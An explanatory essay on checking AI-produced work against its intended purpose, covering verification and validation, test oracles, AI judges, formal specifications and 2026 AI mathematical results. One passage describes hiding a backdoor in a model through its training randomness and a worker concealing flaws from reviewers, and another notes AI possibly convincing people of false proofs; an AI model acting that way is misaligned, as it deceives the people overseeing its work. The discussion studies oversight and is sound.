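# Can machines check whether AI work serves its intended purpose?

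## What it means to check work against its purpose

AI systems write programs and reports, draw up designs, and take actions such as sending a payment or changing a database. A work product is anything of this kind that a system delivers for use. Its intended purpose is whatever the person or organization that wanted it meant it to achieve, whether or not they wrote that down. (European law uses "intended purpose" more narrowly, to mean the use that a provider declares.) Checking work against its purpose means finding out whether the work achieves that purpose.

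People used to do most of this checking by reading the work or trying it out. AI systems now produce more than people can read, so organisations use machines for much of the checking. Automated tests run a program and compare its output with an expected result. Proof checkers confirm each step of a formal mathematical argument. AI judges are models that assess work against given criteria and return a score, a preference, or a pass or fail. Here, "checker" covers all of these as well as human reviewers.

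A machine checker usually compares work against a specification, a written statement of its requirements that can be anything from a two-line brief to a mathematical formula. But work can meet its specification and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

### Verification and validation

Engineers divided this problem into verification and validation long before AI. In 1984, Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American contractor TRW, expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" Textbooks such as GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* still repeat both questions.

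The formal definitions in Boehm's article, which UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduces for students, make the contrast less clear. Verification means determining whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation means evaluating the finished software for compliance with its requirements. Under these definitions, a program could pass validation by matching a document that was wrong from the start, which would not answer the second question.

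Later standards have been inconsistent on the same point. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, lists several definitions. One, from the Project Management Institute, concerns meeting the needs of the customer and other identified stakeholders. Another, from a 2004 software standard, includes evidence that the software solves the right problem. But the glossary's comment on a third definition refers to needs "as stated and agreed", which excludes needs that nobody stated. Unstated needs matter a good deal in AI work, so it is more useful to define validation broadly, as checking that work serves its intended purpose for the people who will use it.

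Medical device law requires manufacturers to make this distinction. Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over device design in 1990, after findings that faulty design caused a significant share of recalls. A device built exactly to its design may still have to be recalled if the design is wrong. The rules that followed required validation to ensure that devices "conform to defined user needs and intended uses", and manufacturers had to test production units under real or simulated conditions of use (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

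That wording is no longer in force. The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which took effect on 2 February 2026, replaced the separate American definition of design validation with international standards. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), makers of all devices above the lowest risk class, and of certain devices within it, must follow the design clause of ISO 13485, a quality standard for device makers. "Validation" takes its meaning from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the general vocabulary of quality management. It means confirmation, through objective evidence, "that the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled", wording that Electropedia's *validation* (2024) repeats.

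The definition no longer mentions user needs, though they probably still matter in practice. In its replies to comments on the new rule, the FDA still describes design review as a way to ensure that a design meets the requirements for the device's intended use and "the needs of the user".

*Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, an FDA training talk by Joseph Tartal, shows how the two checks differ in practice. A firm wants a device to be "portable", which is too vague to check, so it specifies a weight instead. Its first attempt, 3 lb ± 1 kg, mixes units, and the firm corrects it to 3 lb ± 1 lb. The device weighs 3.2 lb on a calibrated scale, so it matches its specification.

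Then a review team notices that lifeguards, beach patrols and the Coast Guard will use the device at sea alongside their other gear. The firm adds a requirement that the device fit in a standard Coast Guard emergency bag, packs some of these bags, and finds that it fits. This is still verification, but against a better specification. For validation, the firm puts production units into bags that Coast Guard crews use at several locations and asks the crews for their assessment. They rate the added weight as negligible and say that having the device in the bag is necessary and important. Weighing the device could not have shown this, and the original 3.2 lb reading would have been a pass even if the crews had hated the device.

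### From purpose to verdict

A simpler example is a sales report written by an AI system. The head of a chain of furniture shops has to decide by Friday whether to close the shop in Leeds, which she suspects is failing. She asks the system for a report on third-quarter sales by shop, compared with last year. The report is meant to help her make that decision well, but she doesn't mention the decision, the deadline or her suspicion. A colleague in her office would have known about them, and it doesn't occur to her to spell them out.

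The system turns her request into a specification. The report must have a table of revenue per shop for July to September in both years, totals that agree with the sales database to the pound, and a comment on anything unusual. Each point is reasonable, but "sales" is ambiguous. It could mean orders taken or orders that customers kept, and the system has picked one without telling her. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, warned that written requirements suffer more often from ambiguities that look definitive than from plain omissions and errors.

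The finished report gives the Leeds shop's takings for the quarter as £460,000 last year and £390,500 this year, a fall of 15%. Both figures are right, but the shop was closed for building work for 21 of the quarter's 92 days this year. Takings per trading day rose from £5,000 to £5,500, an increase of 10%. The sales database has no field for building work, and the specification didn't require one.

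The checker uses a script to recompute the totals from the database and an AI judge to confirm that the report is clear and comments on something unusual. The report does comment on a record week in Bristol. This check reduces "anything unusual" to "some remark about something unusual", because that was the part a judge could confirm from the page.

The last step is a one-word verdict, "pass". The head of the company takes it to mean that she can rely on the report for her decision, and she closes the shop. But the script and the judge established only that the sums are right, the prose is clear and a comment is present.

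Verification succeeded here, and validation would have taken one phone call to Leeds. Most of the damage happened early. The refurbishment was out of reach before the system had written any code, and a more careful script would have recomputed the same totals. Boehm reported a similar pattern in large software projects at TRW and IBM, where requirements and design errors outnumbered coding errors.

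### Where the right answer comes from

To say that a result is wrong, a checker needs a source for the correct result. Software testers call that source the oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on using language models as oracles, divides a test into an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle that determines whether the output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up. In the review's example, a small function that reports whether a year is a leap year returns "false" for 1900. That is correct, since years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but the oracle has to get this fact from somewhere. The review sorts the possible sources of an oracle's authority into seven kinds.

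In the furniture example, the database works as an oracle for the totals, but it can't establish whether the report helps with the decision about Leeds, which a person has to judge.

A good test can at least reveal that a requirement is ambiguous. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends tests that separate plausible but incompatible readings of a requirement. For example, a test of "sales" could include a sofa that a customer bought and then returned. The total depends on whether returned items count as sales, and someone must decide which total is right because the test can't settle that by itself.

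Another problem is deciding which person to ask. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines the oracle for a test *t* and a program version *R*, written Oracle_R(*t*), as the result that *t* ought to have on *R*. The paper rejects the assumption, common in the literature, that every system has a single true oracle that people just don't fully know. Building software is partly a social process, and one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's.

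We also can't judge whether a report serves its purpose until we know whose purpose is meant. The head of the furniture chain is the client, since she ordered the report. The end users might be her board, who will read it before they vote. The people affected include the staff in Leeds, who will never see it. Suppose she has already promised the landlord that she will leave, and wants a report that makes closure look sensible. Giving the 15% fall on its own would then serve her very well, but it would serve the board badly and the staff worse.

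Quality standards partly acknowledge this. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), which prints the new edition of ISO 9000 alongside the 2015 one, includes the older text's statement that quality depends on satisfying customers and also on "the intended and unintended impact on relevant interested parties". But a few paragraphs later, the text limits relevant parties to those who pose a significant risk to the organisation's sustainability if it fails to meet their needs. On this view, the Leeds staff count only insofar as they pose such a risk to the company. The passage also doesn't bind American device makers, because the FDA's rule adopted only the 2015 edition's definitions clause.

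### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A false acceptance happens when a checker passes work that does not serve its purpose, as with the Leeds report. A false rejection happens when a checker fails work that does serve its purpose. If the system had rounded every figure to the nearest thousand, the script would have rejected the report for not matching the database to the pound, even though it would have suited the head of the company.

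A faulty oracle can produce both errors. A tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will reject a correct program for returning "false" for 1900 and accept a broken one that returns "true".

Measuring how often a checker is wrong requires human labels, which are people's own verdicts on individual pieces of work. Suppose the head of the company reads 100 reports that an AI judge has already graded, and finds 88 useful and 12 useless. The judge had passed 85 of the useful reports and 9 of the useless ones.

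| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| She finds it useful | 85 | 3 (false rejections) |
| She finds it useless | 9 (false acceptances) | 3 |

The judge agreed with her on 88 of the 100 reports, but it passed nine of the 12 useless ones. A judge that passed every report would also have agreed with her 88 times. For someone who reads only the 94 reports that passed, the error rate is lower, since about a tenth of them are useless. A rate of agreement with humans is therefore not very informative without knowing how much of the work was bad and which kind of error does more harm.

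### Three degrees of automation

"Automating the checking" might mean three different things, depending on the level at which a machine takes over.

At the first degree, a machine makes each check. The script and the AI judge in the furniture example do this, and so does any automated test. People still decide what the checker should look for and whether it works well.

At the second degree, a machine also decides whether the checker is accurate. This includes calibration, which means adjusting a checker, or correcting its results, until its verdicts match human labels on a sample. The need for human labels is an obstacle to automating this step. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021), a review that predates today's AI judges, noted that an oracle learned from data needs some feedback mechanism to judge its accuracy. It said this would probably require people to judge at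 least some of the decisions, which reduces the savings.

A second AI model could supply the labels instead, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Five AI judges given the same report and database would probably all have passed the Leeds figures. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* advises against treating agreement between models as the truth, and recommends specifying, for each method, which source of authority settles a disagreement. It suggests running a trusted reference program where one exists, asking a person about unresolved requirements, and keeping some independent checks back for evaluation.

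At the third degree a machine also decides what counts as good, and no person's verdict would overturn its choice. A system has not reached this degree if it works out from company emails that the company's head is thinking of closing Leeds and rewrites the specification to suit. It is guessing at her standard, and she can tell it that it guessed wrong.

An AI agent can end up judging its own work without anyone choosing that arrangement. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* rejects the idea of a single true oracle, so someone must decide what a test should have shown. For practical purposes, the paper gives that role to the author of the pull request, the proposed change to the program. It describes this author as "the person (or machine)" who will decide whether a test signal is acceptable. If an AI agent wrote the change and nobody else looks at it, the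 agent also decides what counts as acceptable.

People who disagree about "full automation" often have different degrees of it in mind. An engineer whose tests all run unattended overnight can fairly call the testing fully automated, meaning the first degree. A colleague who objects that someone still has to compare the test results with what customers report means the second. A third person may say that checking can never be fully automated because someone has to decide what the program is for, and all three can be right about the same company.

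## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

Handing work to an AI system saves effort only if checking the result takes less work than redoing it. For some tasks checking is far easier, and the usual argument for delegation starts with those tasks.

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve. A person with no talent for sudoku can check a finished grid by confirming that the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes each contain the digits 1 to 9, and that the grid matches the printed clues.

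Computer scientists compare finding answers with checking them using two classes of yes-or-no question, P and NP. A question belongs to P if a computer can answer it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check within such a limit. One NP question is whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings, but anyone can check a single setting by substituting it into the formula. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions are outside P, which would make checking the evidence for a "yes" easier than answering those questions.

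The argument for delegation extends this to ordinary work. If good work is easy to recognise, a checker less skilled than the worker can accept it and send the rest back. People could then supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because they would only need to recognise a good program or design, not produce one.

### The evidence from ordinary work

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made this argument about alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) wrote that "evaluation is easier than generation". His examples extend well beyond mathematics. Football crowds can tell who is winning, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

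Leike also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. For comparison, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a mistaken idea of what a good paper is. Leike claims only that evaluation is easier than writing when the task is to produce a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

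Checking work is sometimes harder than doing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Leike also mentions nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label and which buyers can't test without laboratory equipment.

The AI researcher Jason Wei tried to say which tasks fall on the easy side. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) starts from sudoku, and NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese commentary on it, lists five conditions:

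- There is an objective right and wrong.
- One check takes only seconds.
- A machine can check many candidate answers at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
- The check gives a graded score, so that answers can be ranked.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the better a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to check. If Wei is right, the tasks AI has done best are mostly those with good checks, so its record on them is a poor guide to how well it does tasks without good checks.

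The fourth condition is the difficult one. The script that checked the Leeds report met the first three but failed the fourth. Finding out whether a check meets this condition takes human labels, because examining the check alone is not enough.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition problem is easy to mark once someone has written an answer key, and a program is easy to check once someone has written good tests. This moves the effort to an earlier stage, which is worthwhile when many answers go through the same check, but much less so for a report that one person needs once.

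Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers in the announcement of the essay, reproduced by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. NOTA6's commentary adds examples of tasks that take longer to check than to do. Checking every fact in an article can take longer than writing it, and a hypothesis that a scientist proposes in an afternoon can take years to test.

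The gap in difficulty between checking work and doing it can also narrow as the worker improves. According to a summary on OKX of research by Yefan Zhou and colleagues, weak models make obvious errors, while strong ones produce elegant solutions that are wrong. Larger checking models brought diminishing returns in some areas, where GPT-4o was sometimes only slightly better than much smaller models. This complicates the argument from NP, in which a false certificate fails the check however clever its author was. Outside formal problems, the checker looks for signs of error, and a better worker leaves fewer of them.

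### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, whom Wentworth takes to believe that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth expects that researching a household item such as a keyboard, water bottle, carpet or refrigerator would usually reveal a defect well worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these defects, so manufacturers have no reason to remove them. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't know what to look for.

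Advice doesn't necessarily help buyers. Luu's *Why is it so hard to buy things that work well?* describes a friend who took poor advice about an air conditioner, when anyone who knew enough to distrust that advice wouldn't have needed it. Luu thinks companies often fare worse than households because they have fewer products to choose from and sellers hide their prices.

In the essay's comments, a reader asked whether Wentworth expects advanced AI to solve problems outside NP. Wentworth replied that most real-world problems are outside it, and gave buying a refrigerator as an example. To put "which refrigerator is best for me?" into NP, a buyer would have to write down a precise test that a refrigerator passes only if it best serves the buyer's long-term values. Wentworth has no idea how to write one. A formal proof that a given model was best wouldn't help either, since the buyer couldn't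 tell whether its assumptions about those values were right.

Another reader objected that this stretches the word "problem". Counting all the settings that make a formula true is probably outside NP too, but a slow computer could still do it by trying every setting. Nobody can describe any computation, however slow, that would choose the refrigerator, so there is not yet a defined problem for complexity theory to classify.

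That seems right, and it shows that the two sides are discussing different problems. The argument from NP is about verification, where the specification is given. Wentworth's complaint is about validation, where the buyer has no specification and might not recognise a correct one.

Wentworth has less evidence about how often delegation fails in practice. The claim that most goods have serious hidden defects rests on personal experience, and Wentworth says that testing it would require researching a great many products in depth. A third reader reported the opposite experience, that looking into popular products mostly turns up clever features. This reader also pointed out that a buyer with an hour to spend wants a purchase that makes life better, and can do without improvements that would take a month of research to find. People constantly defer to others and gain a great deal from it. This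 is a fair argument for purchases such as refrigerators, but a weaker one for work where a single hidden defect could be disastrous.

### Finding a flaw and ruling flaws out

"Checking is easy" can mean that it is easy to confirm a flaw or that it is easy to show there are none. If a tester finds an input that crashes a program, anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program on that input. To show that no input crashes it, the tester has to account for every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, and trying each one at a billion tests a second would take roughly 10²² years.

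The definition of NP is lopsided in the same way. If some setting of a formula's variables makes it true, that setting is evidence that can be checked quickly, but if no setting does, no known form of evidence is always short enough to check quickly. For programs, Rice's theorem also shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

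This matters less than it might seem, because a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. The reviewer can reject anything too tangled to follow and ask for a simpler version. A second AI system can also look for flaws, which a person can often confirm. Debate between AI systems is based on this idea. A proof can go further by showing, in a finite text that a machine can check, that no input ever causes a particular behavior. Engineers now write such proofs for some software.

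But failing to find a flaw doesn't prove that there is none, and a worker that wants to hide a flaw needs only one place where the reviewer won't find it. Leike gives the example of someone who plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the source of randomness during training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it in the code. If the code might be malicious, the reviewer can't safely run it to see what happens, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than checking it.

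Flaws can also go unnoticed because the work can't be tested for years. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could hand alignment research to AI systems at least as good as the top human experts. Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that people can check by experiment or formal methods. That leaves conceptual research, such as an argument about how a system far more capable than today's would behave. Nobody can run the experiment yet, and the argument isn't precise enough for a proof checker.

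Carlsmith sees a problem even with AI systems that aren't working against anyone, because an honest system, like a person, can produce a persuasive argument with a mistake in it. In a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith also stresses that some parts of the field are much harder to check than others, and therefore suggests automating the checkable research first and using its results to help with the rest. This could work, but the final step would still need some way to recognise good conceptual research.

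Leike has come to partly agree with this view. Leike acknowledged in the 2022 essay that its examples don't prove the principle for alignment research, and later wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste.

### Two mathematical results from 2026

Two AI results from 2026 show that the effort needed to check work can vary greatly even in mathematics, which should be the easiest field to check because a proof is either valid or not.

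The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that take a point with several coordinates to another point by means of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or squashes space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse the first one. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions, which the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes it out. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

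f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes some routine algebra, and the rest needs only arithmetic. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The other two coordinates are −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which are both zero. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). Since three points map to the same point, the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open.

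The formula is 216 characters long, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026). 李 reports in *Fable"证伪"雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, a Chinese news report from 20 July, that several people confirmed it independently with symbolic algebra, numerical calculation and exact fractions. Attempts to prove the conjecture had been much harder to judge. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner had claimed proofs in which others later found subtle errors.

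Two months before the Jacobian result, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better than a grid, and that for any fixed ε above zero the count would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) reports arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n.

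Both results are counterexamples, but they have to be checked differently. One map is enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Refuting Erdős's conjecture takes arrangements that continue to exceed the bound as the number of points grows, so the checker has to follow an argument that covers infinitely many cases. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI said the arrangement is too difficult to draw even for a small number of points.

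Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* compares the 216 characters, which a person could check by hand within a day, with the roughly 125 pages of output from OpenAI's model, for which nine mathematicians wrote a 19-page companion paper. The page count is only a rough guide to how much checking the proof needs, because OpenAI published the proof separately from an abridged version of the model's reasoning, and Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original output.

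The companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail about the checking. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked because he knew the relevant number theory, soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he lacked the background for a detailed assessment. Victor Wang thought that checking had gone smoothly because the digested argument fits on a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. So the hard part was mostly finding the right people and holding their attention. OpenAI could do that for a famous problem, but few AI-written proofs will attract the attention of nine mathematicians.

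Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the same paper that the published success leaves out every time an AI system wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

### When a correct result has served its purpose

The 216-character counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture is easier to check than to understand. Hindustan Times concludes that it takes almost no effort to digest, but that is true only of checking it. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and could not see how anyone had arrived at the example. In September he published a way to find one with elementary mathematics, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Others had been trying to understand the example since July, and *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026)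 mentions "a lot of online activity" to understand the geometry behind it.

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that this later work is part of solving a problem. He describes five stages: someone generates a proof, verifies it and explains it, other mathematicians accept it, and eventually it enters the textbooks and standard theory of its field, often in a simpler or more general form. Tao calls the last stage canonicalisation, and considers it the most valuable and "the stage least amenable to optimization by AI tools". It is slow and needs broad agreement among the people who will use the result.

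A backlog of AI-generated proofs awaiting expert review is already forming. Tao points to a public database of Erdős's problems that holds dozens of such proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has yet offered to vouch for them. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that, in the lecture behind the essay, Tao spoke of 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, including the people who prompted them.

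Tao's ranking of the stages is a judgement about how mathematicians work, and nobody has measured it. AI systems may well learn to write good textbooks, but mathematicians would still have to adopt those textbooks, and a proof checker can't determine whether they will.

How much of this matters depends on the purpose. A mathematician who only wanted to know whether to keep trying to prove the three-dimensional conjecture had the answer on the first day. But Tao, following the mathematician William Thurston, wants mathematics to help people think more clearly, and for that purpose the correct formula was only a start. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if it had been formally verified.

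### Whether every checker needs another checker

The objections so far concern the effort and skill that checking requires. Two others are arguments of principle, which would apply even if checking took little effort.

The regress argument starts from an AI judge that has approved a report. Anyone who doubts the judge can test it with a second checker, but then has to trust that checker or test it with a third, and so on without end. Machine checking would therefore always rest on something nobody has checked.

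In formal mathematics, the chain can end in a small program. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, has a core called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, no matter how large or unreliable the model that found it. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on automated theorem proving, observes that people trust a weak system more because it only has to approve small steps. Programmers can also check the checker. Firsov and Livshits propose this in *The Ouroboros of ZK* for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. They want to reduce how much of the system people have to take on trust.

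*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a proof of the unit distance result in 14,831 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checked thousands of steps, but the proof takes two older theorems as given, and its authors had to compare the statements of both by hand with the original publications. A separate version of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems.

They also have to read the main statement. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, warns that the label "Lean-verified" means little until someone has confirmed that the formal version captures the intended claim. He cites an October 2026 paper that found discrepancies between an announced argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and its Lean version. An announced proof can therefore be wrong even if the kernel checks the formal version correctly.

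Outside mathematics, the chain of checks can end in observed results. According to TPTP's notes, only empirical verification gets out of the "cycle of doubt". If a forecasting system predicts next week's sales, the company can wait a week and compare the forecast with the actual sales. The Leeds decision is harder to check, because once the shop has closed nobody will see what it would have earned.

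The regress argument doesn't apply to the first degree of automation, because a machine can check work even if no one has tested the machine. It does apply to the second degree, where a machine also decides whether the checker is accurate. A small kernel can end the regress for formal proofs, once someone has confirmed the statement being proved, and observation can end it for work whose results arrive soon and clearly. An AI judge that grades reports has no small kernel and often no result to wait for, so human labels have to end the regress. At the third degree, neither a kernel nor an observation can settle what should count as good.

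### Predicting a decision and having the right to make it

The authority argument is aimed at that third degree. Suppose an AI system has read every email in the furniture company and can predict exactly what the company's head would want from a sales report and which shops she would close. That doesn't give it the right to close one. On this argument, a machine might know what people want better than they do and still have no authority to decide for them.

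People on all sides of the debate about AI in mathematics leave some decisions to humans. Tao told the congress that mathematicians should set the rules for using AI and "not let external actors define those for us". OpenAI wrote that people choose the problems that matter. These are statements of principle, so evidence about accuracy neither supports nor weakens them.

Hindustan Times makes a related but separate argument that no system should certify itself. It notes that both mathematical results came from inside AI companies, which also helped bring together the mathematicians who examined the results. Using a machine from an unconnected organisation could address this concern about conflicts of interest, but that machine would have no more standing to decide what mathematics is for.

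One reply is that people often delegate such decisions. Patients let surgeons decide what to do during an operation. Companies in a dispute agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's ruling. A board could likewise authorise an AI system to set the standard for its sales reports, and that authorisation would give the system standing.

This is a good reply, but ordinary delegation comes with safeguards. The patient can sue the surgeon, a court can set aside an arbitrator's award in some circumstances, and the board could overrule its system next month. The third degree begins only where no person's verdict would overturn the machine's choice, and the familiar examples don't meet that condition. The authority argument shows that a record of accurate predictions isn't enough to give a machine such power, though it doesn't prove that people could never grant it. The argument doesn't apply to the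 first two degrees, since people there still choose the standard.

A right to overrule the system is also of little use to people who can't tell when to use it. If nobody tells the board about the building work in Leeds, the board will keep renewing the system's authority, much as Wentworth's buyers keep buying the same refrigerator.

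## Writing the purpose down as a specification

The head of the furniture chain might have kept the Leeds shop open if she had told the system what the report was for. A colleague could act on that explanation, and a capable AI model often could too, but a script or a proof checker needs a statement precise enough to check the work against mechanically.

In *Intent Formalization*, Microsoft researcher Shuvendu Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it, because AI systems write code faster than people can review it and the code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

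Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4]. It could also drop every number that appears more than once and return [1,3,4]. The first answer suits someone tidying a mailing list, who wants each customer once, and the second suits someone looking for invoice numbers that occur only once. According to Lahiri, a typical AI model writes a single line of code that keeps one copy of each number. Whether that line is correct depends on what the user wants the list for, which appears in neither the request nor the code.

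### From single examples to full specifications

The simplest way for the user to resolve the ambiguity is to write a test, for example that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4]. But a test checks only its own input, so a program that returned [1,3,4] for every list would pass.

A code contract states conditions that must hold on every run. For the invoice reading, Lahiri gives two: the result must contain only numbers that appear exactly once in the original list, and it must contain all such numbers. The program can check these conditions as it runs, even on inputs nobody anticipated, but it detects a violation only when one happens.

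A logical contract states such conditions in a language designed for proofs, such as Dafny or Verus. A tool called a program verifier then tries to prove that they hold for all possible inputs before anyone uses the program.

At the far end of Lahiri's range, the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. In a system called 3DGen, AI agents translate prose descriptions of network protocols into a specialised language, and a compiler turns that into code that reads incoming data. The system has produced such code for 20 standard formats.

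The more formal methods cover more inputs, but they don't always capture more of the purpose. For example, Lahiri's contract for the invoice reading accepts the incorrect result [1,1,3,4]. Its two conditions check how often a number appears in the original list but not how often it appears in the result, so a program meant to remove duplicates could add one and still pass. The simple test would have caught this error because it requires the result to be [1,3,4]. Lahiri recommends using the different forms together, with tests used to check contracts.

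Writing a rule down can make a checker much more effective. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to infer the rules from the code, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal proofs. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 by review and 21 by proof. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers already knew the bugs and could supply the rule that each one broke. A team that writes its rules in advance has to guess which ones will matter.

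### Sound and complete specifications

A specification, like a checker, can wrongly reject or wrongly accept a result. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects a correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one.

Nobody can try every result, so Lahiri measures both properties on a set of tests. Each test is a pair (i, o), where i is an input and o its correct output. The specification is sound on those tests if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, a tool replaces each correct output o with a wrong one, o′. The completeness score is the share of altered pairs (i, o′) that the specification rejects.

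Lahiri applies this to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists, a and b, have in common. It had two conditions:

- If x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b.
- No element appears twice in the result.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would pass. An empty list satisfies both conditions whatever a and b contain, because it has no elements that could violate them.

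Suppose a is [1,2,3] and b is [2,3,4], so that the correct result is [2,3], and the tool tries four wrong results: [], [2], [2,3,4] and [2,2,3]. The specification rejects [2,3,4], because 4 is not in a, and [2,2,3], because 2 appears twice. It accepts [] and [2], so its completeness score is 2/4, or 50%. The repair changes one symbol in the first condition, from "implies" (⟹) to "if and only if" (⟺):

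x in result ⟺ (x in a and x in b)

Now every shared element has to be in the result. The specification rejects all four wrong results, and its score rises to 100%.

In the same evaluation, the automated measures exposed three mislabeled specifications and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. The human experts who reviewed the specifications had missed all five. People who can easily say what they want from a program may still misread a formal version of it.

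But the measures depend on someone having supplied correct outputs. If both lists contain the number 2 twice, the repaired specification requires the result to contain it once, and automated testing cannot show whether the user wants it once or twice. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A machine can find where a specification conflicts with the user's examples, but the user has to supply the examples.

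Much the same fault is common when AI writes the specification. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,716 files, each containing a Rust program, an AI-written specification and a proof meant to connect the two. Of the files that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% got through three further checks without being flagged. The checks looked for empty specifications, tried concrete inputs and outputs, and compared each specification with a reference version. (The paper uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri.)

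One accepted specification was for a program that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but didn't require it to be one of the lists in the collection. Given the lists [1,2] and [3], the program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

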